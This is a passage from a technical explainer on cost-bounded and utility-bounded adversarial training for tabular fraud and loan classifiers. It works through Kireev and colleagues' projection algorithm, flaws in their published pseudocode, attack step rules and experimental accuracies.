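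Earlier work on weighted projections aimed to estimate signals in which nearly all entries are zero. It gave a high weight to any entry that currently looked small, so that the projection tended to remove it. On the cost ball, each weight is the cost per unit of changing a feature, and the projection removes changes that are small relative to that cost. Attacks in training therefore tend to concentrate on a few fields with low costs.

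Sorting takes on the order of $d\log d$ operations. The rest takes on the order of $d$ if the algorithm keeps running totals of the two sums instead of recomputing them for each candidate. Faster methods exist. *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions* (Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2008) gives an exact projection onto the unweighted ball in expected time proportional to $d$. *Efficient Projection Algorithms onto the Weighted l1 Ball* (Perez, Ament and colleagues, 2020) proposes three algorithms for the weighted ball. Two are linear in $d$ even in the worst case, and the third is quadratic in the worst case but highly competitive in practice.

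Kireev and colleagues build on the sorting method, for which they cite Perez and colleagues and a 2010 conference paper by Slavakis, Kopsinis and Theodoridis. For a table with tens or hundreds of encoded columns, the difference in speed should hardly matter. The sorting method handles only one budget, so adding a rule for categories, such as making the entries of each category vector add up to 1, requires projecting onto several constraints at once.

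### Why not just scale the change down?

Radial rescaling is a simpler way to get back within budget, and at least one study of cost-aware training has used it. It multiplies the whole change by the budget divided by the cost. In the first example the factor is 4/12, and (3, −2, 1) becomes (1, −0.67, 0.33). That point costs exactly $4, so it is a legitimate attack, but it is farther from the proposal than the projection is, at a distance of 2.49 compared with 1.67. With rescaling, $1.67 of the $4 goes to moving C by a third of a unit.

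The damage builds up over several steps. Suppose the loss is linear, so that the gradient is (3, −2, 1) everywhere, and let each step add exactly this vector to the current change:

| After step | Projection | Rise in loss | Rescaling | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.4, −0.8, 0) | 8.8 | (1, −0.67, 0.33) | 4.67 |
| 2 | (4, 0, 0) | 12 | (1, −0.67, 0.33) | 4.67 |

The best attack within $4 spends the full $4 on A, which raises the loss by 3 per dollar, compared with 1 for B and 0.2 for C. Lowd and Meek's result on linear classifiers follows the same logic. Projection finds this attack in two steps. Rescaling never finds it, because adding the gradient and scaling down leaves the perturbation's direction unchanged.

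A neural network's gradient changes direction as the input moves, so rescaling won't necessarily get stuck this completely. But it still doesn't tend to shift the budget from high-cost fields to low-cost ones, so a model trained on the resulting examples may face a much weaker attacker than the budget allows.

### The published algorithm, line by line

The full projection, for a proposed change $\delta$, takes four steps:

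1. Choose the weights $w_i$ by field type and by the sign of $\delta_i$, with half the cheapest switch for one-hot entries.
2. If $\sum_i w_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$, return $\delta$ unchanged.
3. Sort by $|\delta_i|/w_i$ and find the $\lambda$ that is consistent with its own set of survivors.
4. Return $\operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\max(|\delta_i|-w_i\lambda,0)$ for every coordinate.

Kireev and colleagues give their version as Algorithm 3 of the extended paper. The algorithm as printed does not compute the projection, because it omits the absolute values, the test in step 2 and the factor of one half.

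The missing absolute values cause the most obvious errors. Algorithm 3 sorts by $\delta_i/w_i$ and returns $\operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\max(\delta_i-w_i\lambda,0)$. For a decrease, $\delta_i$ is negative, so the algorithm returns 0 whenever $\lambda$ is positive. On (3, −2, 1) with prices (1, 2, 5), the literal algorithm finds $\lambda\approx0.15$ and returns (2.85, 0, 0.23). This result costs exactly $4, so checking only the budget would not reveal the error. But the algorithm has removed the whole change to B and kept part of the change to C, which should be zero.

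An attack that can't lower entries would do worse on categorical features. Switching a customer's card from Visa to MasterCard requires lowering the Visa entry as well as raising the MasterCard entry, so the attack couldn't make the switch.

Without the test in step 2, the algorithm alters changes that were already affordable. Suppose the absolute values are back in place and the proposal is (1, −0.5, 0.1), at the same prices. It costs $2.50 and should stay as it is, but the formula gives $\lambda=(2.5-4)/30=-0.05$. A negative $\lambda$ enlarges every change, so the result is (1.05, −0.6, 0.35), which costs the full $4. The change to C more than triples, although the gradient step barely moved C, and takes $1.25 of the extra $1.50. An attack with this error would always spend its whole budget, and most of the surplus would go to expensive fields whether or not changing them raises the loss.

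Omitting the factor of one half doubles the price of every categorical change. A complete switch changes two entries by 1 each, so at the full weight a $20 card costs $40. For the card payments, where all three priced fields are categorical, this halves the effective budget. The models with budgets of $1, $3 and $10 would still train against every real change they should, since switching both the device and the email domain costs only $0.30. But the $30 model would have an effective budget of $15, less than the $20 price of a card. It would not train against a complete card switch that a real attacker with $30 could afford, so the containment condition would fail.

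The three faults can also combine. A complete switch from Visa to MasterCard costs $20, which is within a budget of $30, so the projection should leave the card vector unchanged at (0, 1). Algorithm 3, applied literally to these two entries, gives (1, 1.5), which represents a full Visa plus one and a half MasterCards.

The pseudocode is not enough to establish what the experiments ran. Kireev and colleagues describe the choice of weights as their only change to the existing sorting method, and the version of that method that Kopsinis and colleagues give has both the absolute values and an exception for points inside the ball. Kireev and colleagues therefore probably had these two steps in their code and omitted them when writing out the algorithm. The missing half is harder to explain this way, because it belongs to the line that they added themselves. Their formula for the total cost does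 include it, so this too may be a writing error, but a reader who wants to reproduce the $30 model should check the weights in the code first.

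## The training loop: inner attack and outer weight update

Besides the projection, training needs a rule for the attack's steps and a rule for updating the model. Algorithm 2 in the extended paper by Kireev and colleagues gives both for one batch of training rows.

### One iteration, line by line

For a budget of $\varepsilon$ and $n$ attack steps, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Set the step length to $\alpha=2\varepsilon/n$.
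2. For each row in the batch, start from no change at all, $\delta=0$.
3. Compute $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, at the current altered row $\bar x+\delta$.
4. Add $\alpha\,g/\|g\|_1$ to $\delta$.
5. Project $\delta$ onto the cost ball.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the attack has taken $n$ steps.
7. Once every row has its perturbation, update the model's parameters:

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}\ell\big(f_\theta(\bar x^{(i)}+\delta^{(i)}),\,y^{(i)}\big)$$

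Here $b$ is the number of rows in the batch (2,048 in the experiments) and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Dividing the gradient by its L1 norm gives every attack step the same length, however steep the loss is.

Only step 5 uses the prices. Step 7 is an ordinary gradient update on the altered rows, with no price or budget term. Raising the price of a card therefore affects the model only by changing the rows it trains on.

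The attack always starts from a perturbation of zero, whereas Mądry and colleagues restarted theirs from random points to check it. It also returns the last perturbation it tried, which may not be the most damaging one. It attacks every row regardless of label, so with card payments it also alters honest payments to look fraudulent, which no fraudster has a reason to do. A defender could probably recover some accuracy by giving honest rows a budget of zero.

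Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and a backward pass, to find how the loss depends on the inputs or the parameters. With 20 attack steps, each iteration needs 21 of these pairs, 20 for the attack and one for the weight update, compared with one in ordinary training. Over 400 epochs (passes over the data), each card payment goes through 8,400 pairs instead of 400. The home loan models train for 100 epochs, so each applicant goes through 2,100 pairs.

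### Why the update treats the attack as fixed

The worst perturbation depends on the model parameters $\theta$, but step 7 holds each $\delta^{(i)}$ at the value the attack returned and differentiates only with respect to $\theta$.

The justification is Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967 about the derivative of a maximum. Write $M(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,\delta)$ for the worst-case loss on one row. If the loss is smooth in $\theta$ and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

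$$\nabla M(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^*)$$

The gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to $\theta$ can be computed by holding $\delta^*$ fixed. A small change in $\theta$ shifts $\delta^*$ slightly, but because $\delta^*$ was already the attacker's best choice, the shift has no first-order effect on the loss.

A model with one parameter, $\theta$, shows this. Let the loss be $\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$, where the perturbation $\delta$ is between −1 and 1. At $\theta=0.5$, the worst perturbation is $\delta^*=0.5$. The worst-case loss is $\theta^2/2$, which has slope 0.5 at that point. If $\delta$ stays fixed at 0.5, the loss is $0.5\,\theta-0.125$, which has the same slope.

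The example also shows how a poor search harms training. If the attack stops at $\delta=0.1$, the slope is 0.1, a fifth of the correct value. If it stays at zero, the slope is zero, and training gets no signal to fix a weakness that remains. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to inexact attacks, but report that training works well in practice against the type of perturbation it uses. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that practitioners usually stop the attack early, and that a result far from optimal can make the update misleading.

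A poor search also makes the training loss hard to interpret. The training loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value may just mean that the attack was weak.

Ties cause trouble even when the attack is perfect. Mądry and colleagues concluded from Danskin's theorem that stepping against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample. It is easy to construct a similar one for the fraud detector. Suppose a model has two parameters and the fraudster has two possible attacks:

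| | Loss if the fraudster fakes the device | Loss if the fraudster changes the email | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | $\theta_1+2\theta_2$ | $\theta_1-2\theta_2$ | the larger of the two |
| Start, θ = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After a step against the device attack, θ = (0.9, −0.2) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| After lowering only $\theta_1$, θ = (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two attacks initially cause the same loss, and the search happens to return the device attack. The update then halves the loss from that attack but raises the loss from the other. A smaller learning rate reduces this rise but doesn't remove it. The last row shows that a better update direction was available.

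Latorre and colleagues designed an update that looks for such directions. With it, models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, gained robustness faster early in training. Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalization, two very common components. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why, but for a defender this gap in the theory is less worrying than a weak attack.

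### The linear case

For a linear model, the inner attack has an exact solution. Let the score be $f(x)=\sum_i v_ix_i+v_0$, and suppose the attacker wants to raise it. Spending a dollar on raising feature $i$ adds $v_i/c_{i+}$ to the score, and spending it on lowering the feature adds $-v_i/c_{i-}$. Let

$$r_i=\max\left(\frac{v_i}{c_{i+}},\ \frac{-v_i}{c_{i-}}\right)$$

be the better of the two. A change to feature $i$ that costs $k_i$ dollars then adds at most $r_ik_i$. Summing over the features gives

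$$\sum_i v_i\delta_i\ \le\ \sum_i r_ik_i\ \le\ \max_i r_i\sum_i k_i\ \le\ \varepsilon\max_i r_i$$

As in Lowd and Meek's result, the attacker does best by putting the whole budget into one feature, here the one with the highest $r_i$. So the largest possible shift is the budget times the largest effect per unit of cost.

Take three features with these coefficients and prices:

| Feature | Coefficient | Price to raise | Price to lower | Most the score can rise per dollar |
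|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $1 | $4 | 2 (by raising it) |
| 2 | −1 | $3 | $2 | 0.5 (by lowering it) |
| 3 | 3 | $10 | $10 | 0.3 (by raising it) |

With a $10 budget, the best attack raises feature 1 by 10 units and the score by 20. In a plain L1 ball of radius 10, the best attack raises feature 3 by 10 units, because feature 3 has the largest coefficient. That attack would cost $100. For $10, the attacker can raise feature 3 by only one unit, which raises the score by 3.

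The prices also make this score easier to raise than to lower. The most efficient way to lower it is to decrease feature 1, which costs $4 per unit and reduces the score by 0.5 per dollar, so an attacker with $10 can lower the score by at most 5. Any norm ball would allow equal shifts in both directions.

The attack's choice of feature also affects the outer update. Suppose a high score means that a payment looks honest, and the model trains on a fraudulent payment with the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{f})$. The gradient with respect to the coefficients is $p\,(x+\delta^*)$, where $p$ is the model's probability that the altered payment is honest. With $\delta^*=(10,0,0)$, the attack's direct effect is to lower coefficient 1 by an additional $10\,\eta p$. Training with the L1 ball would apply that reduction to coefficient 3 instead, so the model would rely less on the feature that is hardest to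 fake.

If training cuts coefficient 1 from 2 to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, features 1 and 2 both give the attacker 0.5 per dollar. Ties like this invalidate Mądry and colleagues' corollary, and adversarial training tends to produce them because it keeps weakening whichever feature is currently the best target.

A neural network is approximately linear for small enough changes to its input. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation to avoid an inner search when training kernel classifiers, which predict from similarity to the training examples. For a norm ball, it replaces the worst-case loss with the ordinary loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the largest rise in loss that a perturbation of length 1 can cause under the approximation. For an L1 ball this is the gradient's largest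 absolute entry, and for the cost ball it would be the largest effect per dollar. The approximation is only good for small $\varepsilon$, and a complete switch from Visa to MasterCard is not a small change, so the attack takes many steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

### Steps in feature units, a budget in money

The step rule in Algorithm 2 has a flaw that the linear example exposes. The step length $2\varepsilon/n$ is a distance between encoded rows, but $\varepsilon$ is a sum of money. In a plain L1 ball both are lengths, and $n$ steps of this size cover twice the radius, enough to reach the boundary with room to spare. In the cost ball, the boundary along a feature priced at $c$ per unit lies $\varepsilon/c$ units away. The attack starts from zero, and the projection never lengthens a change, so $\delta$ can never exceed an L1 length of $2\varepsilon$. It can reach the boundary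 only if

$$2\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{c},\quad\text{that is,}\quad c\ \ge\ 0.5$$

Even this assumes that the gradient lies entirely along one feature. In the linear example, feature 1 has a third of the gradient's L1 norm, so with $10 the attack can raise feature 1 by at most 6.67 units, not 10. Running Algorithm 2 by hand for 20 steps gives (5.68, −1.37, 0.16), which raises the score by 13.2 instead of the best possible 20. More steps don't help, because each one shrinks in proportion. In a plain L1 ball, the same rule gets 89% of the best possible rise for these coefficients, compared with 66% here.

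For the card payments, the mismatch depends on the field. One unit of L1 length costs $0.05 for the device, $0.10 for the email domain and $10 for the card, since a complete switch has length 2. With 20 steps, each step has length $\varepsilon/10$:

| Field | Share of the budget used by one step along it | Share used by 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 0.5% | 10% |
| Email domain | 1% | 20% |
| Card | 100% | the projection holds it at 100% |

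The attack crawls along the cheap fields and can use up the whole budget on the expensive one in a single step.

This matters most for the model with a $1 budget, whose attack can move a total of 2 units. Switching both the device and the email domain costs only $0.30 but takes 4 units. The training attack therefore can't reach this combination, even though it is inside the cost ball and a real fraudster could easily afford it. With a $3 budget, the limit is 6 units, which is enough in principle.

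The attack may fall well short of these limits. Algorithm 2 takes the norm of the whole gradient, including columns the attacker can't change, and the projection then cancels the movement along those columns. If the three changeable fields accounted for a tenth of the gradient's norm, the $1 model's attack could move them by only 0.2 units in total, a tenth of one switch. The code may drop the fixed columns first, but the pseudocode doesn't include that step.

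On the other hand, short steps keep the attack away from some of the absurd points that the relaxation allows. The device vector (−9, 10), which the relaxation lets an attacker buy for a dollar, is 20 units from its starting point. This protection is a side effect of the step length and disappears if the defender changes the encoding. Recording a field in thousands multiplies its price per unit by 1,000, so the same steps cost 1,000 times as much. The step rule therefore makes the method depend on arbitrary units again, which prices were supposed to prevent.

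Kireev and colleagues use the same rule in the PGD attack that they compare with their graph search. On the Twitter data, likes cost $0.025 each. If the PGD attack used unscaled like counts, it could spend at most 5% of its budget on likes, whether it ran for 100 steps or 1,000. The step length may explain part of PGD's disadvantage on this data.

### Better steps for an L1 ball

Researchers working on images ran into a related problem with the plain L1 ball. The usual PGD step follows the direction of steepest ascent, the one that raises a linear function most for a given step length. For L2 this is the direction of the gradient, and for L-infinity it is the sign of every gradient entry. For L1 the step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient, which is very slow for an image with thousands of coordinates. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for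 Multiple Perturbations*, call the L1 version of PGD highly inefficient. Each step of their attack, SLIDE, changes a fixed fraction of the coordinates, those with the largest gradients, by equal amounts.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives a better reason for doing this. A pixel must stay between 0 and 1, so once the best pixel reaches its limit, the attack has to use the rest of its budget on the next best. The paper shows that, for a reasonable range of budgets, the steepest step within these limits changes more than $2\varepsilon$ pixels on average, or over 24 at its usual $\varepsilon$ of 12. Its attack, L1-APGD, starts by changing a fifth of the coordinates at once and changes fewer as it goes. Its steps start at the full radius and can shrink to $\varepsilon/10$, the length of every step in Algorithm 2 with $n=20$. It also keeps the highest-loss point it has found.

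For the cost ball, steepest ascent changes the coordinate with the largest gradient per dollar. This choice doesn't depend on units, because recording a field in thousands multiplies both its gradient and its price by 1,000. Ignoring the prices when choosing coordinates would be a serious mistake, as the linear example shows for a budget of $10 and 20 steps:

| Step rule | Final change | Rise in score |
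|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 2 | (5.68, −1.37, 0.16) | 13.2 |
| One unit per step along the largest gradient | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| One dollar per step on the largest gradient per dollar | (10, 0, 0) | 20 |
| Algorithm 2, with each feature measured in dollars | (10, 0, 0) | 20 |

The last row is the simplest fix. If the features are scaled so that one unit of each costs a dollar, the cost ball becomes a plain L1 ball, and the steps and the budget are in the same unit again. A feature that costs a different amount to increase than to decrease needs a separate unit for each direction, which the code could choose from the sign of the gradient.

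Changing one coordinate at a time suits numeric fields better than categories. To switch a customer from Visa to MasterCard, the attack might first raise the MasterCard entry without lowering the Visa entry. The data then describes a customer with both cards until a later step lowers the Visa entry.

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, used in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), is an alternative that needs no projection. It finds the point of the allowed set that would be best if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way towards it. On the cost ball, that point puts the whole budget on a single coordinate. Because the ball is convex, the attack never leaves it and can use the full budget whatever the feature costs are. Tramèr and Boneh report that SLIDE beats this method on images, but Frank-Wolfe's slow start should matter less when there are only a few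 fields to change.

A defender might also want to cap how far any single field can move, which would exclude vectors like (−9, 10). Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested such caps on images. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, attacks with a cap of at most 32/255 per coordinate kept a median of 97% of their success by spreading the change over more pixels. A payment with three changeable fields leaves little room to spread the change, so the figure probably doesn't carry over to payments.

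Their more useful result here is that projecting onto the budget and the cap together at every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping the finished perturbation. Croce and Hein found a milder version of the same problem in attacks that project onto the L1 ball and then clip to the pixel range. These attacks leave part of the budget unused and cannot reach some allowed points.

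### When training collapses

Adversarial training sometimes fails through catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the attack it trains on and almost nothing else. This failure can't be detected from the training metrics. Pan (2026) recorded one such collapse in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, using an L-infinity ball and a single-step attack. Accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the model still resisted the training attack and its accuracy on unaltered images rose.

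Using several steps prevents most of these failures for L-infinity, but L1 training is more fragile. Croce and Hein saw it collapse even with multi-step PGD. They also cite an earlier attempt by Maini and colleagues, whose model had less than 8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 12. Croce and Hein tentatively suggest that standard L1 attacks always change about the same number of pixels, so the model is never trained on the rest of the L1 ball. Training with ten steps of L1-APGD, which varies that number, gave a model with 60.3% accuracy under their strongest set of attacks, compared with 51.9% for the best earlier model.

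Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, also blame steps that change only a few coordinates. Their single-step method, Fast-EG-L1, moves along the full gradient and then projects onto an L1 ball with twice the target radius. On CIFAR-10, it reached 50.3% accuracy under attack without collapsing. Training with an adaptive multi-step attack reached 55.8% but took about four times as long. When Fast-EG-L1 used the target radius instead of doubling it, accuracy under attack was only 38.2%.

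Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied attacks limited by the number of pixels they change rather than by the total change. They trace collapse in this setting to single-step attacks that choose the wrong pixels. The same could happen with tabular data, where the attacker's main difficulty is choosing which field to change.

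Algorithm 2 follows the full gradient, as Fast-EG-L1 does, so it avoids the steps along only a few coordinates that Jiang and colleagues blame for collapse. But its examples may still lack variety, because the projection removes changes that are small relative to their cost and the attack always starts from the same point. All of the evidence on collapse comes from images, and a table with three changeable fields has fewer directions for the attack to miss than an image with 3,072 coordinates.

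A defender can check for collapse during training by running a different attack, which takes little compute. The graph search, for example, can test 500 payments in 8 to 83 minutes. Pan's remedy for a detected collapse is to reset the model's parameters to their running average over recent training, which stayed robust through the collapse. The reset worked only with a training loss that Pan designed to keep that average robust.

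### A budget that follows the gain

Cost-bounded training gives every row the same budget, so it assumes that a fraudster would spend as much to push through a $60 payment as a $500 one. Utility-bounded training sets the budget from what the attacker stands to gain. Let $g(x)$ be the gain from a successful attack on row $x$, here the amount of the payment. The attacker's profit is $g(x)-c(x,x')$, and Kireev and colleagues assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the profit is at least $\tau$. Rearranging gives a limit on the cost:

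$$g(x)-c(x,x')\ge\tau\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c(x,x')\le g(x)-\tau$$

Each row therefore gets the budget

$$\varepsilon(x)=\max\big(g(x)-\tau,\ 0\big)$$

and the rest of Algorithm 2 stays as it was. The step length presumably has to follow each row's own budget too. Rearranging in this way requires the gain to stay fixed during the attack, so the fraudster can't change the amount.

Take two payments and a required profit of $50, one of the values in the experiments:

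| Payment | Budget | Real changes within the budget | Card vector if the whole budget goes on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $10 | device, email or both | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $500 | $450 | any combination | (−21.5, 22.5) |

A payment of $50 or less gets no budget, and the model trains on it unaltered. Raising $\tau$ weakens the defence, because it assumes an attacker who ignores small profits. At $\tau=\$500$, the highest value used in training, both payments in the table would be unprotected.

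Since the amount is also an input, a neural network can learn to use the card type for small payments and ignore it for large ones. A linear model can't, because its coefficient for card type is the same at every amount.

The individual prices matter much less under this objective. Changing all three fields costs $20.30, so any payment worth more than $\tau$ plus $20.30 is open to every real attack. The price of a card matters only for payments just above $\tau$. Prices matter even less for the home loans, where about $4,340 buys a change to every listed field except income and the credit scores, while $\tau$ ranges from $300,000 to $800,000. Most applicants are therefore either fully protected or not protected at all, and an error of a few hundred dollars in the price of a forged document has almost no effect. The defender has to guess the attacker's required profit instead.

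The objective changes the strength of the attack on each row, but the update still averages the loss over the batch with equal weights. Missing a $500 fraud therefore adds no more to the average than missing a $60 one at the same predicted probability. A defender who wants to minimize money lost, rather than the number of successful attacks, would also have to weight the rows by amount.

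## Experiments with cost-bounded and utility-bounded training

Kireev and colleagues tested cost-bounded and utility-bounded training on a card payment dataset (IEEE-CIS) and a home loan dataset (HomeCredit). All the defended models were TabNets, which are neural networks designed for tabular data.

| | IEEE-CIS | HomeCredit |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | about 600,000 payments | about 300,000 applicants |
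| Fields the attacker can change | 3 | 28 of 33 |
| Attacker's gain | amount of the payment | amount of the loan |
| Passes over the data | 400 | 100 |
| Budgets, cost-bounded training | $1, $3, $10, $30 | $10, $100, $300, $1,000, $4,000 |
| Required profits, utility-bounded training | $0, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200, $500 | $300,000, $400,000, $600,000, $800,000, $1 million |

The HomeCredit settings here come from the plots of the results, which differ from the paper's parameter table. The table lists budgets of $1, $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and a required profit of $500,000 instead of $1 million. The plots are probably right, because the text discusses the $4,000 and $1 million models. A smaller error is that one plot's axis shows the attacker's required profit as $3 million to $10 million, ten times the range in its companion plot. The conference version's formula for the utility-bounded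 budget also omits τ, which would make all the utility-bounded models identical. Their accuracies differ, so the code must have included it.

### The attack that does the testing

Kireev and colleagues use PGD to produce the training examples, but they test the finished models with the graph search over real rows, which they call Universal Greedy. The search needs no gradients, so it also works on decision trees. For each change to a single field that fits within the budget, it divides the resulting shift in the classifier's score by the cost of the change, then makes the change with the best ratio. It stops when the classifier gives the wrong answer. Numeric fields move along a fixed grid, so the search can miss attacks that lie between grid points.

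The search keeps only its single best candidate, and this can be expensive. Suppose a model flags payments with a fraud score above 0.5 and gives these scores to versions of one payment:

| Version | Fraud score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | $0 |
| New device | 0.60 | $0.10 |
| New email domain | 0.45 | $0.20 |
| New device and email domain | 0.65 | $0.30 |
| New device and card | 0.40 | $20.10 |

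The search changes the device first because that lowers the score by 3 per dollar, compared with 2.25 per dollar for changing the email domain. After that, a new email domain would raise the score, so the search selects a new card instead. The resulting evasion costs $20.10, although another was available for $0.20.

Mistakes of this size are rare. Kireev and colleagues compared the greedy search with uniform-cost search, a slower method that always finds the cheapest successful attack. On the undefended TabNet for card payments, the greedy attacks cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Across all three types of model tested (logistic regression, boosted decision trees and TabNet), they cost 1.80 times the minimum on average. The median was exactly the minimum, but a few outliers cost more than 100 times the minimum.

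They also ran PGD against TabNet, with 100 and with 1,000 steps, and converted its output back to real rows. The greedy search succeeded more often and at lower cost for every budget. PGD's step length may account for some of that gap, as the previous section explained, but for testing a defence it's enough that the greedy search is the stronger attack.

Keeping more candidates hardly improved the search. At a budget of $10, it succeeded on 45.3% of card payments, averaged over the three types of model, whether it kept 1, 10 or 100 candidates, but keeping 100 took almost six times as long.

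In the same table, the success rate for a single candidate and an unlimited budget is hard to explain. At the assumed prices, changing all three fields costs $20.30, so raising the budget from $30 to unlimited should not increase the success rate. With 10 or 100 candidates, the rates at the two budgets are identical, at about 56%. With a single candidate, the setting used in all the other experiments, the rate rises from 56.6% to 68.2%. Kireev and colleagues describe the success rates as equal to within a percentage point for every number of candidates, but the 68.2% is an exception. Either the run that produced it used different settings, or the search at $30 misses many attacks within that budget. If the search does miss them, the tests below make the defences look somewhat better than they are.

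The search is also less well tested on the hardest cases. The comparisons with PGD and the cheapest attack used only undefended models and covered the card payments and Twitter accounts, but not the home loans, which have 28 changeable fields.

### Undefended models

An attacker could alter almost every payment that the undefended TabNet classified correctly and make the model misclassify it, for an average profit of $125. Boosted trees were the most accurate model, at 83% compared with 77% for TabNet, but were also vulnerable. The attack success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower than against TabNet, but logistic regression was only 62% accurate.

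The home loan models did worse. Attacks succeeded roughly 80% to nearly 100% of the time, even for an attacker with $1, who can change little besides the ten-cent fields, such as the weekday and hour of the application. An average successful attack gained $400,000 to $600,000, because Kireev and colleagues count the whole loan as gain. That is reasonable for an applicant who never intends to repay, but far too high for one who only wants a loan that the bank would otherwise refuse.

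The success rate is measured over only the examples that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a less accurate model gives the attacker fewer examples to start from. Robust accuracy is therefore the clean accuracy times one minus the success rate. The printed formula divides by all test examples instead, but then the undefended TabNet's success rate could not exceed 77%. The attacker's profit, which the paper calls utility, is an average over successful attacks only.

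### What a defence has to beat

Kireev and colleagues compare the defences with two reference models. One has no defence. For the other, they zero out every field that the attacker can change, in both training and testing, so no attack in the cost model can affect this model.

| Clean accuracy | TwitterBot | IEEE-CIS | HomeCredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.775 | 0.755 | 0.680 |
| Changeable fields masked | 0.773 | 0.685 | 0.556 |
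| Random baseline | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

The masked model is a strong baseline, and more papers on robustness should include one. A defence that scores below it is not worth using, since deleting the columns would give a safer, more accurate model that takes much less compute to train.

It also explains why the experiments omit TwitterBot from this point on. Masking lowers performance there by only 0.2 percentage points, so a better defence could recover almost nothing. It could recover up to 7 points on the card payments and 12.4 points on the home loans.

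A random baseline of 0.500 implies that about half the payments in the test data are fraudulent, whereas most real payments are honest. If a model with an accuracy of 0.70 makes errors equally often on both classes, it flags 30% of honest payments, which is too many for a bank to accept. The experiments are useful for ranking defences, but they don't describe a fraud detector that a bank could use.

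### Cost-bounded training against a fixed budget

In the first test, the attacker has a fixed budget, as in training. Kireev and colleagues report that, on both datasets, the attacker makes a substantial profit only by spending more than the defender assumed. The profit is large when the defender greatly underestimates the budget, as when an attacker with $1,000 targets a home loan model trained to resist a $10 budget.

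The plots also give the clean accuracy of each trained model:

| IEEE-CIS budget | Accuracy | HomeCredit budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.77 | No defence | 0.68 |
| $1 | 0.73 | $10 | 0.68 |
| $3 | 0.72 | $100 | 0.67 |
| $10 | 0.69 | $300 | 0.67 |
| $30 | 0.66 | $1,000 | 0.67 |
| | | $4,000 | 0.63 |
| Fields masked | 0.685 | Fields masked | 0.556 |

The undefended card payment model scores 0.77 in these experiments and 0.755 in the table of reference models. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary across repeated runs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise.

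On the card payments dataset, the $30 model is less accurate than the masked one, and Kireev and colleagues agree that masking is preferable at this budget. The $10 model is only slightly more accurate than the masked one. This result is less surprising given that masking is the best any defence could do on this dataset.

An attacker with between $0.30 and $20 can give a payment any device and any email domain but can't change the card. If the model lets through even one payment in a group that differs only in device and email domain, every fraudster in the group can switch to that version. The model then catches none of the group's fraud, and blocking the other versions would only stop honest customers. The best defence therefore gives the same answer for the whole group, which means that it ignores the device and the email domain. A defender can achieve this by deleting those two columns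 and training normally. With $20.30 or more, the attacker can change all three fields, so by the same argument the best defence is the masked model.

Kireev and colleagues did not test a model with only the two cheap fields masked. That model would be the right comparison for the $1, $3 and $10 models, which in theory can't outperform it against an attacker who spends less than $20. The three models also show that the relaxation reduces accuracy. Their budgets allow exactly the same real changes, yet accuracy falls from 0.73 to 0.69 as the budget rises. Some of the one-point drop between $1 and $3 may come with a gain in real robustness, since the training attack at $1 takes steps too short to switch both fields. The three-point drop between $3 and $10 probably comes from training the model to resist fractional changes to card type, which a real attacker can't make.

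HomeCredit is a better test of the method because no fixed set of columns to delete matches the attacker's budget. An attacker with $100 can change one of the $100 fields or several phone details, but not both. The $1,000 model loses only one point of accuracy and stays 11 points above the masked model, which is the most convincing result in the paper for cost-bounded training. The $10 model loses no measurable accuracy, presumably because the hour of an application does little to predict whether the applicant will repay.

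### Utility-bounded training against a profit-seeking attacker

A profit-seeking attacker spends up to the gain minus a required profit. The plots give these accuracies for the models trained against one:

| IEEE-CIS required profit | Accuracy | HomeCredit required profit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.75 | $1 million | 0.68 |
| $200 | 0.73 | $800,000 | 0.66 |
| $100 | 0.70 | $600,000 | 0.61 |
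| $50 | 0.69 | $400,000 | 0.60 |
| $20 | 0.69 | $300,000 | 0.57 |
| $10 | 0.66 | | |
| $0 | 0.68 | | |

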